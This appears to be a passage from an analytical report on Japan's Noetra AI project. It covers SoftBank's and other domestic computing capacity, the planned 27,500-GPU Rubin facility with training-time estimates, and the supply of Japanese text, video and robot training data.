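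The Sakai data centre has been delayed further. SoftBank and the electronics company Sharp agreed in 2024 to convert most of Sharp's display factory there. SoftBank (2024) aimed for full operation in 2025, with more than 150 MW at first and over 400 MW later. By the time it bought the site in March 2025, the opening had moved to 2026 (The Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank Acquires Sharp Factory to Establish OpenAI Collaboration Hub in Japan*). The target is now fiscal 2027. If Sakai opens on the last day of that fiscal year, it will open only about two months before Noetra's facility.

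The planned 110 exaflops is also a target, and SoftBank may not install all the equipment at once. SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) describes a building "capable of housing" that much computing power. At the May 2026 briefing, Miyakawa's team compared that capacity to 100,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs and said that Tomakomai should eventually be several times larger. They added that SoftBank would choose carefully when to speed up investment, and that partners and outside capital would pay for some of it (SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026)).

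The spending so far reflects this caution. By August 2025, SoftBank had announced ¥135 billion of investment in AI data centres, including about ¥100 billion for the Sakai purchase. An analyst asked whether the remaining ¥35 billion could pay for 50 MW at Tomakomai and 150 MW at Sakai. Management replied that the total covered only the spending announced so far and would probably change (SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for Q1 FY2025* (2025)). The ¥35 billion is well below w.media's figure of ¥65 billion for Tomakomai alone, possibly because SoftBank's total left out later spending or money from other sources.

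Three months later, SoftBank forecast only ¥7.0 billion of AI data centre investment for all of fiscal 2025, and it had already spent ¥6.1 billion of that. Management attributed the low figure for the second half to timing and expected larger investments later, according to SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025). In May 2026, SoftBank set aside ¥1.0 trillion for strategic investments over three years, which could pay for a lot of equipment but is also meant for acquisitions and other businesses.

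The first building of a newer SoftBank data centre at Nara Ikoma, east of Osaka, opened in October 2025 and can hold liquid-cooled racks for AI, according to Baxtel's data centre directory entry, *SoftBank*. SoftBank announced the GB200 system two months later without naming its location.

### What SB Intuitions has trained

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions develops the Sarashina family of Japanese language models and was the first intended user of the B200 cluster. It built a model with about 460 billion parameters in fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025. SoftBank installed the B200s four months later, so SB Intuitions must have trained this model on older equipment. The model is less than half the size of the one in Nikkei's report but far larger than PLaMo-100B. Building it gave SoftBank some of the most relevant experience among Noetra's backers.

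The commercial product is much smaller. SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. to Build the World's Largest AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025) announced Sarashina mini, with 70 billion parameters, and said the new cluster would speed up work on larger models. SoftBank planned to offer Sarashina mini to companies through an API from 28 November 2025 (SoftBank (2025)). The following month, SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025) said Sarashina's development would also use the GB200 system.

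SoftBank's July 2025 announcement gives the sizes of these models but no test scores or training token counts, so it shows little about their quality or how hard they were to train. If a dense 70-billion-parameter model were trained on 2 trillion tokens, the number used for PLaMo-100B, it would need 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the B200 cluster could complete in about three days. SoftBank said it would train several versions of Sarashina mini in succession to prepare for larger models, and a cluster of this size makes that practical.

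SoftBank has modest ambitions for Sarashina mini. In November 2025 its management said it would use models such as OpenAI's for tasks that need academic-level intelligence, and its own for narrower work such as call-centre inquiries. SoftBank has had enough computing power to train a sparse trillion-parameter model since mid-2025 but has been selling a 70-billion-parameter one, possibly because it judged that a larger model wouldn't pay for itself. Noetra has government funding and less need to earn a quick return, but it will still need good data and enough engineers.

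### SoftBank as shareholder, employer and supplier

SoftBank owns part of Noetra, lends it engineers and has promised it infrastructure. At the August 2026 results briefing, Miyakawa's team said SoftBank would contribute "as much as possible" to development, including by assigning people who had built Sarashina (SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026)). When asked about its own GPUs, the company said it would use its data centres and computing platforms mainly for its own services, primarily for inference (running finished models). That could leave some capacity for Noetra, but it doesn't suggest that SoftBank is setting aside a large cluster for it.

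SoftBank has good commercial reasons to keep the capacity. In May 2026 it opened a test version of its AI Data Center GPU Cloud, which rents out GPUs including the GB200s, and scheduled the full launch for October (SoftBank (2026)). It is also working with Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary to offer computing inside Japan, a partnership it said came about because it had equipment available immediately. Noetra's investors may also compete for the machines. Telecompaper's *SoftBank, Yaskawa Electric trial physical AI platform using GPU cloud* reports that the robot maker Yaskawa, one of the 44 investors, used the service to develop a system for handling flexible objects.

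SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue was ¥255.8 billion in fiscal 2025, and the company expects it to grow by 30% a year until fiscal 2027 (SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026)). That would add about ¥174 billion, mostly from AI computing and data centres. Some of this capacity is already under contract to customers SoftBank has not named. Growth was faster in the six months to September 2026, at 37%, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%*.

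SoftBank aims for a gross margin of at least 30% in this business, which creates a conflict of interest if Noetra is a customer. If SoftBank owned 15% of Noetra and charged it ¥1 billion more for computing, SoftBank would receive the full ¥1 billion as the supplier but bear ¥150 million of the extra cost as an owner. It would bear even less if the government covered Noetra's computing bill. The lead companies' stakes were reported only as more than 10% each, but SoftBank would have a similar incentive to charge more with any minority stake.

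The engineers on loan from SoftBank make this harder to manage. They may know SoftBank's clusters better than other companies' clusters, which could save Noetra weeks of setup, but they also have a reason to prefer SoftBank's machines when another supplier might be cheaper. Noetra's president also worked at SoftBank. Noetra's first model, a Japanese reasoning model for AI agents, could compete with Sarashina for the same business customers, although SoftBank could equally build its next products on Noetra's model.

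SoftBank won't necessarily overcharge Noetra. It could rent computing to Noetra cheaply because a good domestic model would bring customers to its cloud, and few Japanese companies can offer 4,000 recent GPUs in one cluster. But neither Noetra's July announcement nor SoftBank's August answers include a price, a reserved share of capacity or any rule for handling the conflict of interest. Noetra could address most of that conflict by asking for competing offers, keeping staff seconded from SoftBank out of purchasing decisions, and publishing the rate it pays.

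### Other domestic providers

KDDI, another large telecoms company, is the most obvious alternative. It has opened a 48 MW AI data centre on a different part of the Sharp site in Sakai. According to Mingtiandi's *Japan's KDDI Launches Service at 48MW Osaka AI Data Centre*, KDDI built the centre in six months, reusing the factory's power and cooling equipment. SoftBank had planned to save time the same way. SoftBank's project is about three times as large, but KDDI's speed suggests that the old factory is not the main reason for SoftBank's delay.

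At the ratio of computing capacity to electrical power in SoftBank's own Sakai plan, 48 MW could support about 38 exaflops. This is an estimate based on the power supply, and KDDI may have installed far fewer GPUs than that power could run. KDDI is also linked to the project through its research subsidiary, which is one of Noetra's participants.

Sakura Internet rents out GPUs through Koukaryoku PHY, a "bare metal" service that gives customers entire physical servers, which suits large training runs. Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project* reports that Sakana AI, another Noetra participant, chose the service for a model project in the fourth phase of the state-backed GENIAC programme. Whether Sakura Internet could train Noetra's main model depends on how many GPUs it can connect in a single cluster. A K2-style run needs at least 256 just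 to fit in memory.

Foreign developers also want Japanese capacity. Baxtel, citing Nikkei, reported in October 2026 that NTT Data was in final talks to build a data centre for Anthropic in Osaka. The centre could draw up to 500 MW, ten times the first phase at Tomakomai, and cost as much as ¥1 trillion. In slides published by Japan's communications ministry, SoftBank (2025) estimated that the country would need 1,960 exaflops by 2030, more than 100 times the capacity of SoftBank's current fleet. SoftBank has an interest in a high forecast because it sells computing, but if demand grows even a fraction as fast, Noetra will get better terms by reserving capacity early.

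## The planned facility of 27,500 Nvidia GPUs

Noetra's own facility would be about six and a half times as fast as all the GPUs SoftBank now runs in Japan combined. It could train a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in about a day and a dense model of that size in a few weeks. Noetra has published the facility's size and dates, but as of early December 2026 it has not named a site or a builder, and there appear to be no public reports of a firm order for the chips.

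### Specification

The plan calls for 27,500 Rubin GPUs, 13,750 Vera CPUs and 140 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to NVIDIA (2026). The CPUs are general-purpose processors that feed data to the GPUs and coordinate their work. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operation in June 2028.

The chips come in Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, each with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* puts the total at 382 racks. That many full racks would hold 27,504 GPUs, so Nvidia probably rounded its figures.

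The facility's power works out at 5.1 kilowatts per GPU, or about 370 kilowatts per rack. Industry estimates for one of these racks are closer to 200 kilowatts. Cooling, storage and networking will use some of the difference, and the rest may be spare capacity for more racks later.

### How the racks train one model

Nvidia's NVLink connects the 72 GPUs inside each rack, and its Ethernet system, Spectrum-X, connects the racks, according to TechSpot. By Nvidia's specifications, NVLink is about nine times as fast per GPU, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack.

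Memory makes this possible. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, which gives a rack 20.7 terabytes. That is barely more than the 18 terabytes needed to train a trillion-parameter model with the Adam optimiser. Engineers can free most of that space by dividing the optimiser's numbers among many racks. Training a mixture of experts could then work like this:

1. Each rack holds a complete copy of the model, divided among its 72 GPUs. With 384 experts per layer, as in Kimi K2, a GPU would hold five or six experts from each layer.
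2. Each rack gets different training data. In every layer, tokens travel over NVLink to the GPUs that hold their experts, and the results travel back.
3. The GPUs work backwards from the errors to calculate the gradients.
4. The racks exchange their gradients over Ethernet and average them. Every rack then makes the same adjustments, so all the copies stay identical.

The cycle repeats hundreds of thousands of times. Because every rack waits for the average, one faulty GPU can stop the whole run. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs. At the same failure rate per chip, 27,500 GPUs would have about 13 interruptions a day. Noetra's engineers will need software that saves progress often and replaces failed machines automatically, and they will have little chance to test it at this scale before the facility opens.

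### Total speed and training time

Nvidia's specifications give the Rubin GPU a peak of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers (FP8), without the shortcut of skipping zeros. The total is:

27,500 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ = 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or 481 exaflops

With 16-bit numbers, each GPU can perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and the facility would reach 110 exaflops, which is the figure to compare with SoftBank's 16.8 exaflops. At the 4-bit speed Nvidia advertises for running finished models, the facility would reach 1,375 exaflops.

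The table applies the training-time formula to the K2 and dense cases, assuming the whole facility works on one run without interruption.

| Speed achieved | Exaflops in use | Model built like Kimi K2 | Dense trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% of the 8-bit peak | 168 | 5 hours | 8 days |
| 17% of the 8-bit peak | 82 | 10 hours | 17 days |
| 35% of the 16-bit peak | 38.5 | 22 hours | 36 days |

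The middle row is the best guide. DeepSeek-V3, which used 8-bit numbers for most of its training calculations, reached about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak. Its developers used only about 2,000 GPUs, though, and utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow.

The 10-hour estimate for K2 is too low because exchanging gradients would become the bottleneck. Moonshot adjusted K2's parameters after every 67 million tokens. The whole facility could do the calculations for that many tokens in about 0.16 seconds, but averaging 2 terabytes of gradients among the racks would take about 0.28 seconds at the network's full speed. The run would take 18 hours if the GPUs could calculate and exchange gradients at the same time, and 28 hours if they had to alternate. The dense model needs about 5 seconds of calculation per adjustment, so the exchange would barely slow its training.

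Noetra thus doesn't need a facility of this size just to train a sparse trillion-parameter model. In 90 days at the middle row's speed, the machines could perform 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about 200 training runs like K2's or five for a dense model. Training on video could use that much. A model with as many active parameters as K2 would need about 76 days to train on 100 million hours of video at 30 frames per second, and longer with the extra attention computation for long clips. Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed experiments would also take up time on the machines, as would other developers if Noetra shares them.

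By these calculations, a few dozen racks could train a sparse trillion-parameter model in under two weeks, although Nvidia said the facility would support models of that size "as the AI factory expands", which might suggest that the first racks won't be enough.

### The comparison with ABCI 3.0

The market research firm IDC independently estimates in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) that the facility's total theoretical FP8 performance will be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0. ABCI 3.0 is a public AI supercomputer run by AIST, Noetra's partner in the government contract.

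ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, each with an 8-bit peak of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of 12.1 exaflops. The planned facility's 481 exaflops is 40 times as much, which is consistent with IDC's lower bound of 30. If the ratio were exactly 30, each Rubin GPU would perform only 13.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a quarter below Nvidia's specification.

Comparing the two machines in FP8 favors the new one, because Nvidia has improved its chips' 8-bit speed much more than their 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers, the facility would be only 18 times as fast as ABCI 3.0. Noetra's engineers will get the full speedup only if their models train reliably with 8-bit numbers.

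### Comparison with other large clusters

The facility is very large by Japanese standards. RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia are planning another large machine, FugakuNEXT, but it is for scientific computing and isn't due until around 2030. Noetra's plan is already modest by American standards. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025, mostly from the H100 generation. Noetra's 27,500 Rubins would equal about 110,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 240,000 in 8-bit, so in mid-2028 Noetra would have roughly the computing power xAI had three years earlier.

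The table includes several later projects. *Nebius to build 310MW AI factory in Finland's Lappeenranta* (Pattanaik, 2026) covers the two Finnish sites. The news agency AAP carried the announcement from Nscale, a data-centre company that plans to host Nvidia racks for Microsoft. The Ohio figures are from Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Figures marked with an asterisk are estimates that assume Noetra's 5.1 kilowatts per GPU.

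| Site | Power | GPUs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus, Memphis | About 300 MW | About 200,000 | Running in 2025 |
| Nebius, Mäntsälä, Finland | 75 MW | No estimate | Running in 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | About 1,000 MW | No estimate | Planned for 2026 |
| Nebius, Lappeenranta, Finland | Up to 310 MW | 61,000* | First operation in 2027 |
| Nscale for Microsoft, West Virginia | Up to 1,350 MW | 265,000* | In stages from late 2027 |
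| **Noetra, Japan** | **140 MW** | **27,500** | **June 2028** |
| OpenAI, Ohio | 8,000 MW | 1.6 million* | Announced in August 2026 |

Nscale's agreement with Microsoft is a letter of intent, and large sites often open later and smaller than their developers announce. Even so, the first two gigawatt-scale projects on the list would each have several times Noetra's capacity. OpenAI's site would have 57 times as much power as Noetra's. SB Energy, another SoftBank affiliate, will build and own OpenAI's site.

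The facility could repeat the training of Kimi K3 in about a day and a half if that run took 10²⁵ FLOP, so computing power is unlikely to stop Noetra from matching the open models Japanese companies use now. Keeping up with the largest American developers through 2031 is much less realistic, since they can run far more experiments at once.

### Site, power supply and builder

Neither Noetra nor Nvidia named a location in July. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that the chips are expected to go to Sakai, in Osaka Prefecture, but cited no source.

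Sakai is a plausible site because of SoftBank's data centre in the former Sharp factory there. SoftBank plans 140 megawatts of power and 110 exaflops of computing at the site, and Noetra's 27,500 GPUs would also use 140 megawatts and provide 110 exaflops with 16-bit numbers. SoftBank aims to open the data centre by March 2028, three months before Noetra's target. KDDI's data centre nearby is too small.

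The match could still be a coincidence. Any 140-megawatt building filled with the same racks at the same density would have about the same speed, and SoftBank published its figures before the government had selected Noetra. SoftBank also bought the factory with OpenAI in mind, and in August it described its data centres as mainly for its own services. If the two projects are the same, a total of Japan's planned capacity should include the 110 exaflops only once.

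SoftBank could share the site more easily if it expanded the power supply. In 2025 The Asia Business Daily, citing Nikkei, reported a plan to reach 250 megawatts by 2028. Noetra's machines would need 140 megawatts, which would leave SoftBank 110 for its own machines, whereas a 140-megawatt supply would leave it none.

A different site would probably need a new grid connection, which can take longer than constructing the building. Running at full power all year, the facility would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity. Noetra has not announced an electricity supplier, although JERA, Japan's largest power generator, is one of its investors.

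The builder is also unconfirmed. Two weeks before the launch, *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) called Foxconn a likely infrastructure partner. Foxconn assembles Nvidia's servers and is Sharp's largest shareholder, so it would be a natural choice, but the July announcements don't mention it. Noetra's investors include the construction companies Kajima and Daiwa House and the cooling specialist Daikin, which could also take part in the work, but none of them has announced a role.

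### Whether June 2028 is early enough

Noetra has 14 months to build the facility. Caillavet (2026) reports that KDDI opened its Sakai data centre less than 10 months after buying the building, but KDDI needed only a third as much power and could reuse the factory's equipment. Noetra's schedule looks achievable in a building with power already connected, but tight on empty land. In either case it could slip, as SoftBank's did at Sakai.

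If the facility opens at the end of June 2028, nine months remain before the omni-modal model is due in March 2029. The main training run should take little of that time, since even a dense trillion-parameter model needs only 17 days on the whole facility. That leaves most of the nine months for getting the machines to work reliably, running trials and training the model further on particular tasks.

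Noetra could also manage with only part of the facility open. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both expect it to start up in phases, based partly on Nvidia's remark about expansion. Both articles describe the timetable as undisclosed, although Noetra gives June 2028 for the start of operations in its own release. It doesn't promise there that all 27,500 GPUs will be running by then. With a tenth of them, Noetra could train the K2 case in about four days, but the dense case would take nearly six months, leaving no time to repeat a failed run.

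If the facility were delayed by six months, Noetra could still train a sparse model there before the deadline, but it would have to run nearly all its experiments elsewhere and transfer the finished design to the new machines late in the project. It can protect itself against a delay by choosing a sparse design and reserving enough capacity from other providers to finish without the facility.

### Waiting, renting or buying in phases

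The Rubin chips will no longer be new when the facility opens. CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had Rubin racks running by July 2026, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026). The design will have been in commercial use for almost two years by June 2028, and for more than four and a half by the programme's end in March 2031. In 2025, Nvidia scheduled a faster version, Rubin Ultra, for 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, for 2028.

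Noetra may still be free to change its plans. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026), a Bloomberg report reposted by ChinaTechNews.com, refers to a "Rubin order" but also says that Japan is "planning to buy" the chips. Reports also differ on the buyer. 台灣產經新聞網 wrote that the government would purchase the chips, while The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* stresses that Noetra is establishing the facility, which differs from a government purchase.

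Suppose that chips on sale in mid-2029 offer twice the speed for the same money. The table gives a simple calculation of what Noetra would gain and lose by waiting, with computing measured in months of the planned facility's full output.

| Purchase plan | Available by March 2029 | Available by March 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in June 2028 | 9 months | 33 months |
| Half in June 2028, half in June 2029 | 4.5 months | 37.5 months |
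| Everything in June 2029 | None | 42 months |

Waiting a year to buy all the GPUs gives the most computing in total but misses the interim deadline. Buying half at the start and half later still provides 4.5 months' worth of computing before that deadline, far more than the K2 case requires, and 14% more by the end of the programme than buying everything at the start. If the later chips offered less than about 1.6 times the speed for the same money, Noetra would get more computing by buying everything at the start.

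Phased buying also depends on the building. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) covers Nvidia's plans to distribute power inside data centres as 800-volt direct current. A hall wired and cooled only for today's racks might need expensive changes before it could take later ones. OpenAI seems to be planning for this at a site in Ohio, which NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* presents as intended for several generations of Nvidia chips. Noetra could ask for the same flexibility before construction starts in April 2027.

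Renting is the strongest alternative for a sparse model. A thousand rented Rubin GPUs could train the K2 case in about 12 days, though the dense case would take 15 months. Some Rubin capacity will reach Japan before Noetra's facility opens, because KDDI will install Rubin servers at Sakai in fiscal 2027 (クラウド Watch, *KDDI、大阪堺データセンターの推論環境にAIモデルを拡充、2027年度には「NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8」を導入*, 2026). KDDI intends them for running finished models, and each server links only eight GPUs, so they would suit generating synthetic data and testing better than the main training run.

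The case for owning a large facility is that Noetra would need thousands of GPUs almost continuously for several years, for video training and reinforcement learning. A rental provider could raise its prices or give the machines to another customer. Ownership would also make it easier to keep factory data under one operator's control. A first phase of perhaps half the planned size therefore looks sensible, with the rest to follow once Noetra has chosen a model design and knows how much video it can obtain.

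## The data the model needs

Noetra should be able to find enough text for a trillion-parameter model, although only a modest share of it can be Japanese. Recordings of physical work are much scarcer. The government expects them to be Japan's advantage, but most haven't been made yet, and no shareholder appears to have publicly promised Noetra any.

### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | What the model learns from it | Main difficulty |
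|---|---|---|
| General text and program code | Facts, reasoning, following instructions, writing software | Quality more than quantity |
| Japanese text | Natural Japanese, local law, customs and business practice | Limited supply |
| Images, video and sound | What things look and sound like, and how scenes change | Rights, privacy and computing cost |
| Records of physical action | What a movement does, how much force to use, how machines wear | Very little of it exists |

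A video of someone tightening a bolt shows the movement but not the force. A robot records camera images many times a second, along with joint positions, motor commands and sometimes touch readings, so a model can learn what each command does. Factory sensor logs usually come without images. A model can learn from them how temperature or vibration changes before a machine fails, but only if someone noted when it failed.

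### How much Japanese text there is

Training a trillion-parameter model takes roughly 15 to 20 trillion tokens. Japan's National Institute of Informatics has already collected 19.5 trillion, according to its summary of LLM-jp-4, about six times as many as for the previous version. The institute used roughly 10.5 trillion in the main training run and 1.26 trillion in a later stage. It has published the collection, so Noetra could start from that.

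Estimates for Japanese text are much smaller. By 2024, Naoaki Okazaki and colleagues in Tokyo had filtered several years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 312 billion characters of Japanese, or very roughly 0.2 trillion tokens. PLaMo-100B was trained on 0.7 trillion Japanese tokens. LLM-jp-3, the institute's previous series, had about 1 trillion in its training mix, nearly a quarter of them from PDF files in the National Diet Library's web archive.

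A top-down estimate gives about 15 trillion tokens of Japanese text, but one trillion is a better guide to what Noetra could have ready soon. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Japanese accounts for about 5% of the pages in Common Crawl, which would imply the 15 trillion. However, Epoch's figure allows for training on the same text several times and includes pages that no public archive holds. Developers also discard most of the text they download.

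Noetra can reuse that text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. Four passes over 1 trillion tokens would supply about a quarter of a run like K2's. The rest would have to be foreign-language text, code or synthetic data.

Copyright is less of an obstacle in Japan than in many countries. Since 2019, Japanese law has allowed developers to copy works for machine learning unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner's interests. However, NEDO's call for proposals listed respect for others' rights in data and existing models as a selection criterion.

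### Foreign-language and synthetic text

Facts and reasoning carry over well between languages. If the supply of clean Japanese is anywhere near 1 trillion tokens, most of the 11.7 trillion used to train LLM-jp-4 must have been something other than clean Japanese. The larger LLM-jp-4 model still scored 7.82 on the Japanese edition of MT-Bench, a conversation test, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 7.14 for Qwen3-8B. The institute also tuned the model on about 1.3 million instructions, so the score doesn't reflect the training text alone. On a broader set of Japanese tests, the model was only about level with Qwen3-8B.

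A developer can also add Japanese after a model's initial training. Okazaki's group continued training Meta's Llama 2 on about 100 billion tokens, mostly Japanese, and the model's Japanese scores kept rising throughout. Style is harder to learn from text in other languages, as Qwen3-8B's low score for Japanese writing showed. Noetra should therefore train on its best Japanese text several times and worry less about making Japanese the majority of its data.

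Synthetic data can stretch a small supply of training text. Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2 by having a model rewrite encyclopedia text in different styles. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions was 23.8% after training ten times on the original text and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rewritten versions. The facts were the same, so the gain came from the varied wording. Moonshot was cautious with K2 itself and rewrote each collection at most twice.

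Rewriting cannot supply facts that neither the source nor the rewriting model contains, and it can repeat the model's mistakes many times. It works best where software can check the result, as with mathematics and code. It would help little with undocumented practices at a particular factory, for example.

Many AI companies forbid customers to use their models' output to train a competitor, which also limits the choice of model for writing the text. In its May 2026 briefing on robot models, NEDO reserved the right to direct which models the funded developers use to generate synthetic data. Noetra could avoid the companies' restrictions by using open models whose licences allow training on their output, though its own model would then inherit some of their tendencies and errors.

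### Images, video and sound

The web contains far more video than Noetra could process. The harder problem is finding material that is useful and safe to use. In its summary of a 2025 project on image-and-language models, AIST describes copyright, personal information and bias as problems with web images. Its researchers generated artificial images, measured how useful they were for training and kept the better ones. This reduces but doesn't remove the need for real images.

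Some Japanese companies own video that isn't on the web. The security company Asilla has 8 million security-camera clips of unusual events, according to NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*. Asilla plans to turn them into about 1.5 million descriptions and question-and-answer pairs for training models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The self-driving software company TIER IV is collecting road data with NEDO's support and also generating synthetic scenes (TIER IV, 2025).

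Asilla's project is also a reason to doubt that companies need Noetra's model. The project starts from Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model. A company can download such a model and train it on its own computers without sending data abroad. The privacy argument therefore applies mainly to models that companies use over the internet, though a domestic model would still protect against changes in foreign licences or release policies.

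### How much robot data exists, and what more of it does

Generalist AI, an American start-up, has the largest collection that a developer described in 2025. That November, it reported 270,000 hours of object handling, growing by 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, the collection would have passed 800,000 hours by December 2026. Other well-documented collections are much smaller, including AgiBot World, an open dataset from China, and EgoScale, which Nvidia researchers built from video of people's hands.

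| Collection | Hours | Source of the movements |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI (November 2025) | 270,000 | Real-world object handling |
| EgoScale (February 2026) | 20,854 | First-person video of people |
| AIRoA-0 (November 2026) | 16,151 | People using a recording device |
| AgiBot World (2025) | 2,976 | Robots |

These hours aren't equivalent. Human recordings are cheaper, but software must convert a person's hand movements into something a robot can do.

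More data does help. AgiBot's researchers found that models first trained on their dataset performed 30% better on average than models trained on an older collection pooled from many laboratories. Generalist AI reported that prediction errors fell along a power law as it added data, meaning each doubling cut the error by about the same percentage. If each doubling cut the error by 10%, going from AIRoA-0's 16,000 hours to a million hours, about six doublings, would cut it by about 47%. However, Generalist's dataset is private, and a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes more tasks.

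The variety of the data seems to matter more than the number of hours recorded. Researchers at Tsinghua University collected over 40,000 demonstrations and found that performance in unfamiliar places improved with the number of environments and objects in the data. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For Noetra, ten hours of data from each of a thousand workplaces would probably be more useful than ten thousand hours from one production line.

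In *ロボット基盤モデルへの取組み* (2026), Yukiyasu Domae of AIST cites an estimate that robotics would need about 100,000 more years of recordings to match the language and image data on the internet. A million hours is only 114 years. The 100,000-year gap somewhat overstates the problem, because a robot model can start from a general model that has already learned from text and video. Domae's colleagues adapted an existing robot model with 1,100 demonstrations, totaling about six hours, and produced a working system that followed spoken or written instructions.

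### Publicly funded collection in Japan

The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) runs the main shared data collection. In its application guidelines, *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボティクス分野の生成AI基盤モデルの開発に向けたデータプラットフォームに係る開発（委託）」に係る公募要領* (2025), NEDO offered up to ¥20.5 billion over four years to develop a data platform, and it judged applicants partly on how widely they would share data, models and know-how with others in Japan. It then gave the work to AIRoA, as Chiang reported in *Japan's NEDO commissions AIRoA to build data platform for robot foundation models*.

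AIRoA's goal, according to a job advertisement, is to collect one million hours of humanoid robot data. The ¥20.5 billion comes to ¥20,500 per hour of data, though it also has to cover computing and model development. That could pay for an operator and part of the cost of a robot, so the target isn't absurd. But the data behind AIRoA-0 amounts to less than 2% of the target. According to NEDO, AIRoA is also putting robots in at least 35 households, where it plans to collect about 7,000 hours of data, and it plans to collect another 6,000 hours in mock-up homes.

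A METI programme pays companies to develop ways of making manufacturing data "AI-ready" and then spreads the methods to other firms. A separate scheme pays for datasets and systems for exchanging them. On 14 May 2026, METI and NEDO chose nine AI-ready data projects and two robot-model projects (*METI and NEDO back AI-Ready data and robotics models under GENIAC*, 2026). The nine projects mainly develop methods, so Noetra shouldn't count on them for much training data.

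Thirteen more robot projects began in October 2026 under a funding call with a budget of about ¥24 billion. The state pays half of a large company's costs and two thirds of a small one's. NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）* lists targets in hours for five of the thirteen.

| Developer | Work | Target | What it plans to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | Humanoid robots in factories and warehouses | 150,000 hours by September 2029 | Some data on five-fingered hands |
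| MW | Housework in Japanese homes | 150,000 hours over three years | Dataset and trained models, through AIRoA |
| SB Intuitions | Packing and cable handling on production lines | 10,000 hours | Data from mock-ups, without core technology or sensitive information |
| KDDI | Shop work | 3,500 hours | Its dataset, except business secrets and personal information |
| XNOVA | Power tools on building sites | 3,000 hours | Up to 1,000 hours |

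The five targets add up to 316,500 hours, and Atom and MW account for 95% of that. MW's plan looks feasible in theory because 50 recording booths would each have to produce 1,000 hours a year, or four hours per working day. Atom expects only 10,000 hours from 30 robots by August 2027, so its total depends on building 170 more in the following two years. A review after the first year could end either project's funding.

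With one camera at 30 frames per second, all 316,500 hours would come to about 8.7 trillion tokens, more than half of K2's training data. Most of these tokens would come from nearly identical frames, so the collection's size overstates how much information it contains. Atom and MW finish in September 2029, six months after Noetra's omni-modal model is due. Noetra could use their early recordings for that model, but the full collection would mainly help the final one.

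Under NEDO's terms, the funded developers must return their results to both AIRoA's project and Noetra's. NEDO will settle the details with each developer, but its briefing gives examples, including robot recordings for AIRoA's training data, lists of useful tasks and reports on how well AIRoA's model handled those tasks. If raw recordings reach Noetra at all, they will therefore probably come through AIRoA.

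### Whether manufacturers' data is an advantage

According to GENIAC (2026), METI's Toshikazu Okuya told a workshop in July 2026 that one of the project's main strengths would be workplace data that nobody can collect or use outside Japan. IT-Online's report on Nvidia's announcement also lists real-world industrial data among the things the project brings together. This data can help Noetra only if it exists in usable form, companies hand it over, and it improves a general model.

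Japanese factories already have some of this data, such as machine logs, inspection images and maintenance records. Japanese companies also supply about 70% of the world's industrial robots, according to METI's May briefing, but selling a robot doesn't give the maker the buyer's data. China had more than 2 million industrial robots at work in 2024, compared with about 450,000 in Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Conventional robots also repeat fixed programmes, so a year of their logs may contain little more information than a day's.

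The recordings that physical AI needs most are largely missing. In its February briefing, NEDO said there was an overwhelming shortage of robot data. In May, it said developers can't collect data until companies use the robots, but companies won't use them until they work. Okuya's plan includes creating new datasets on friction and touch. Japan's advantage is therefore mostly access to good places to record, which is valuable but takes years to turn into data.

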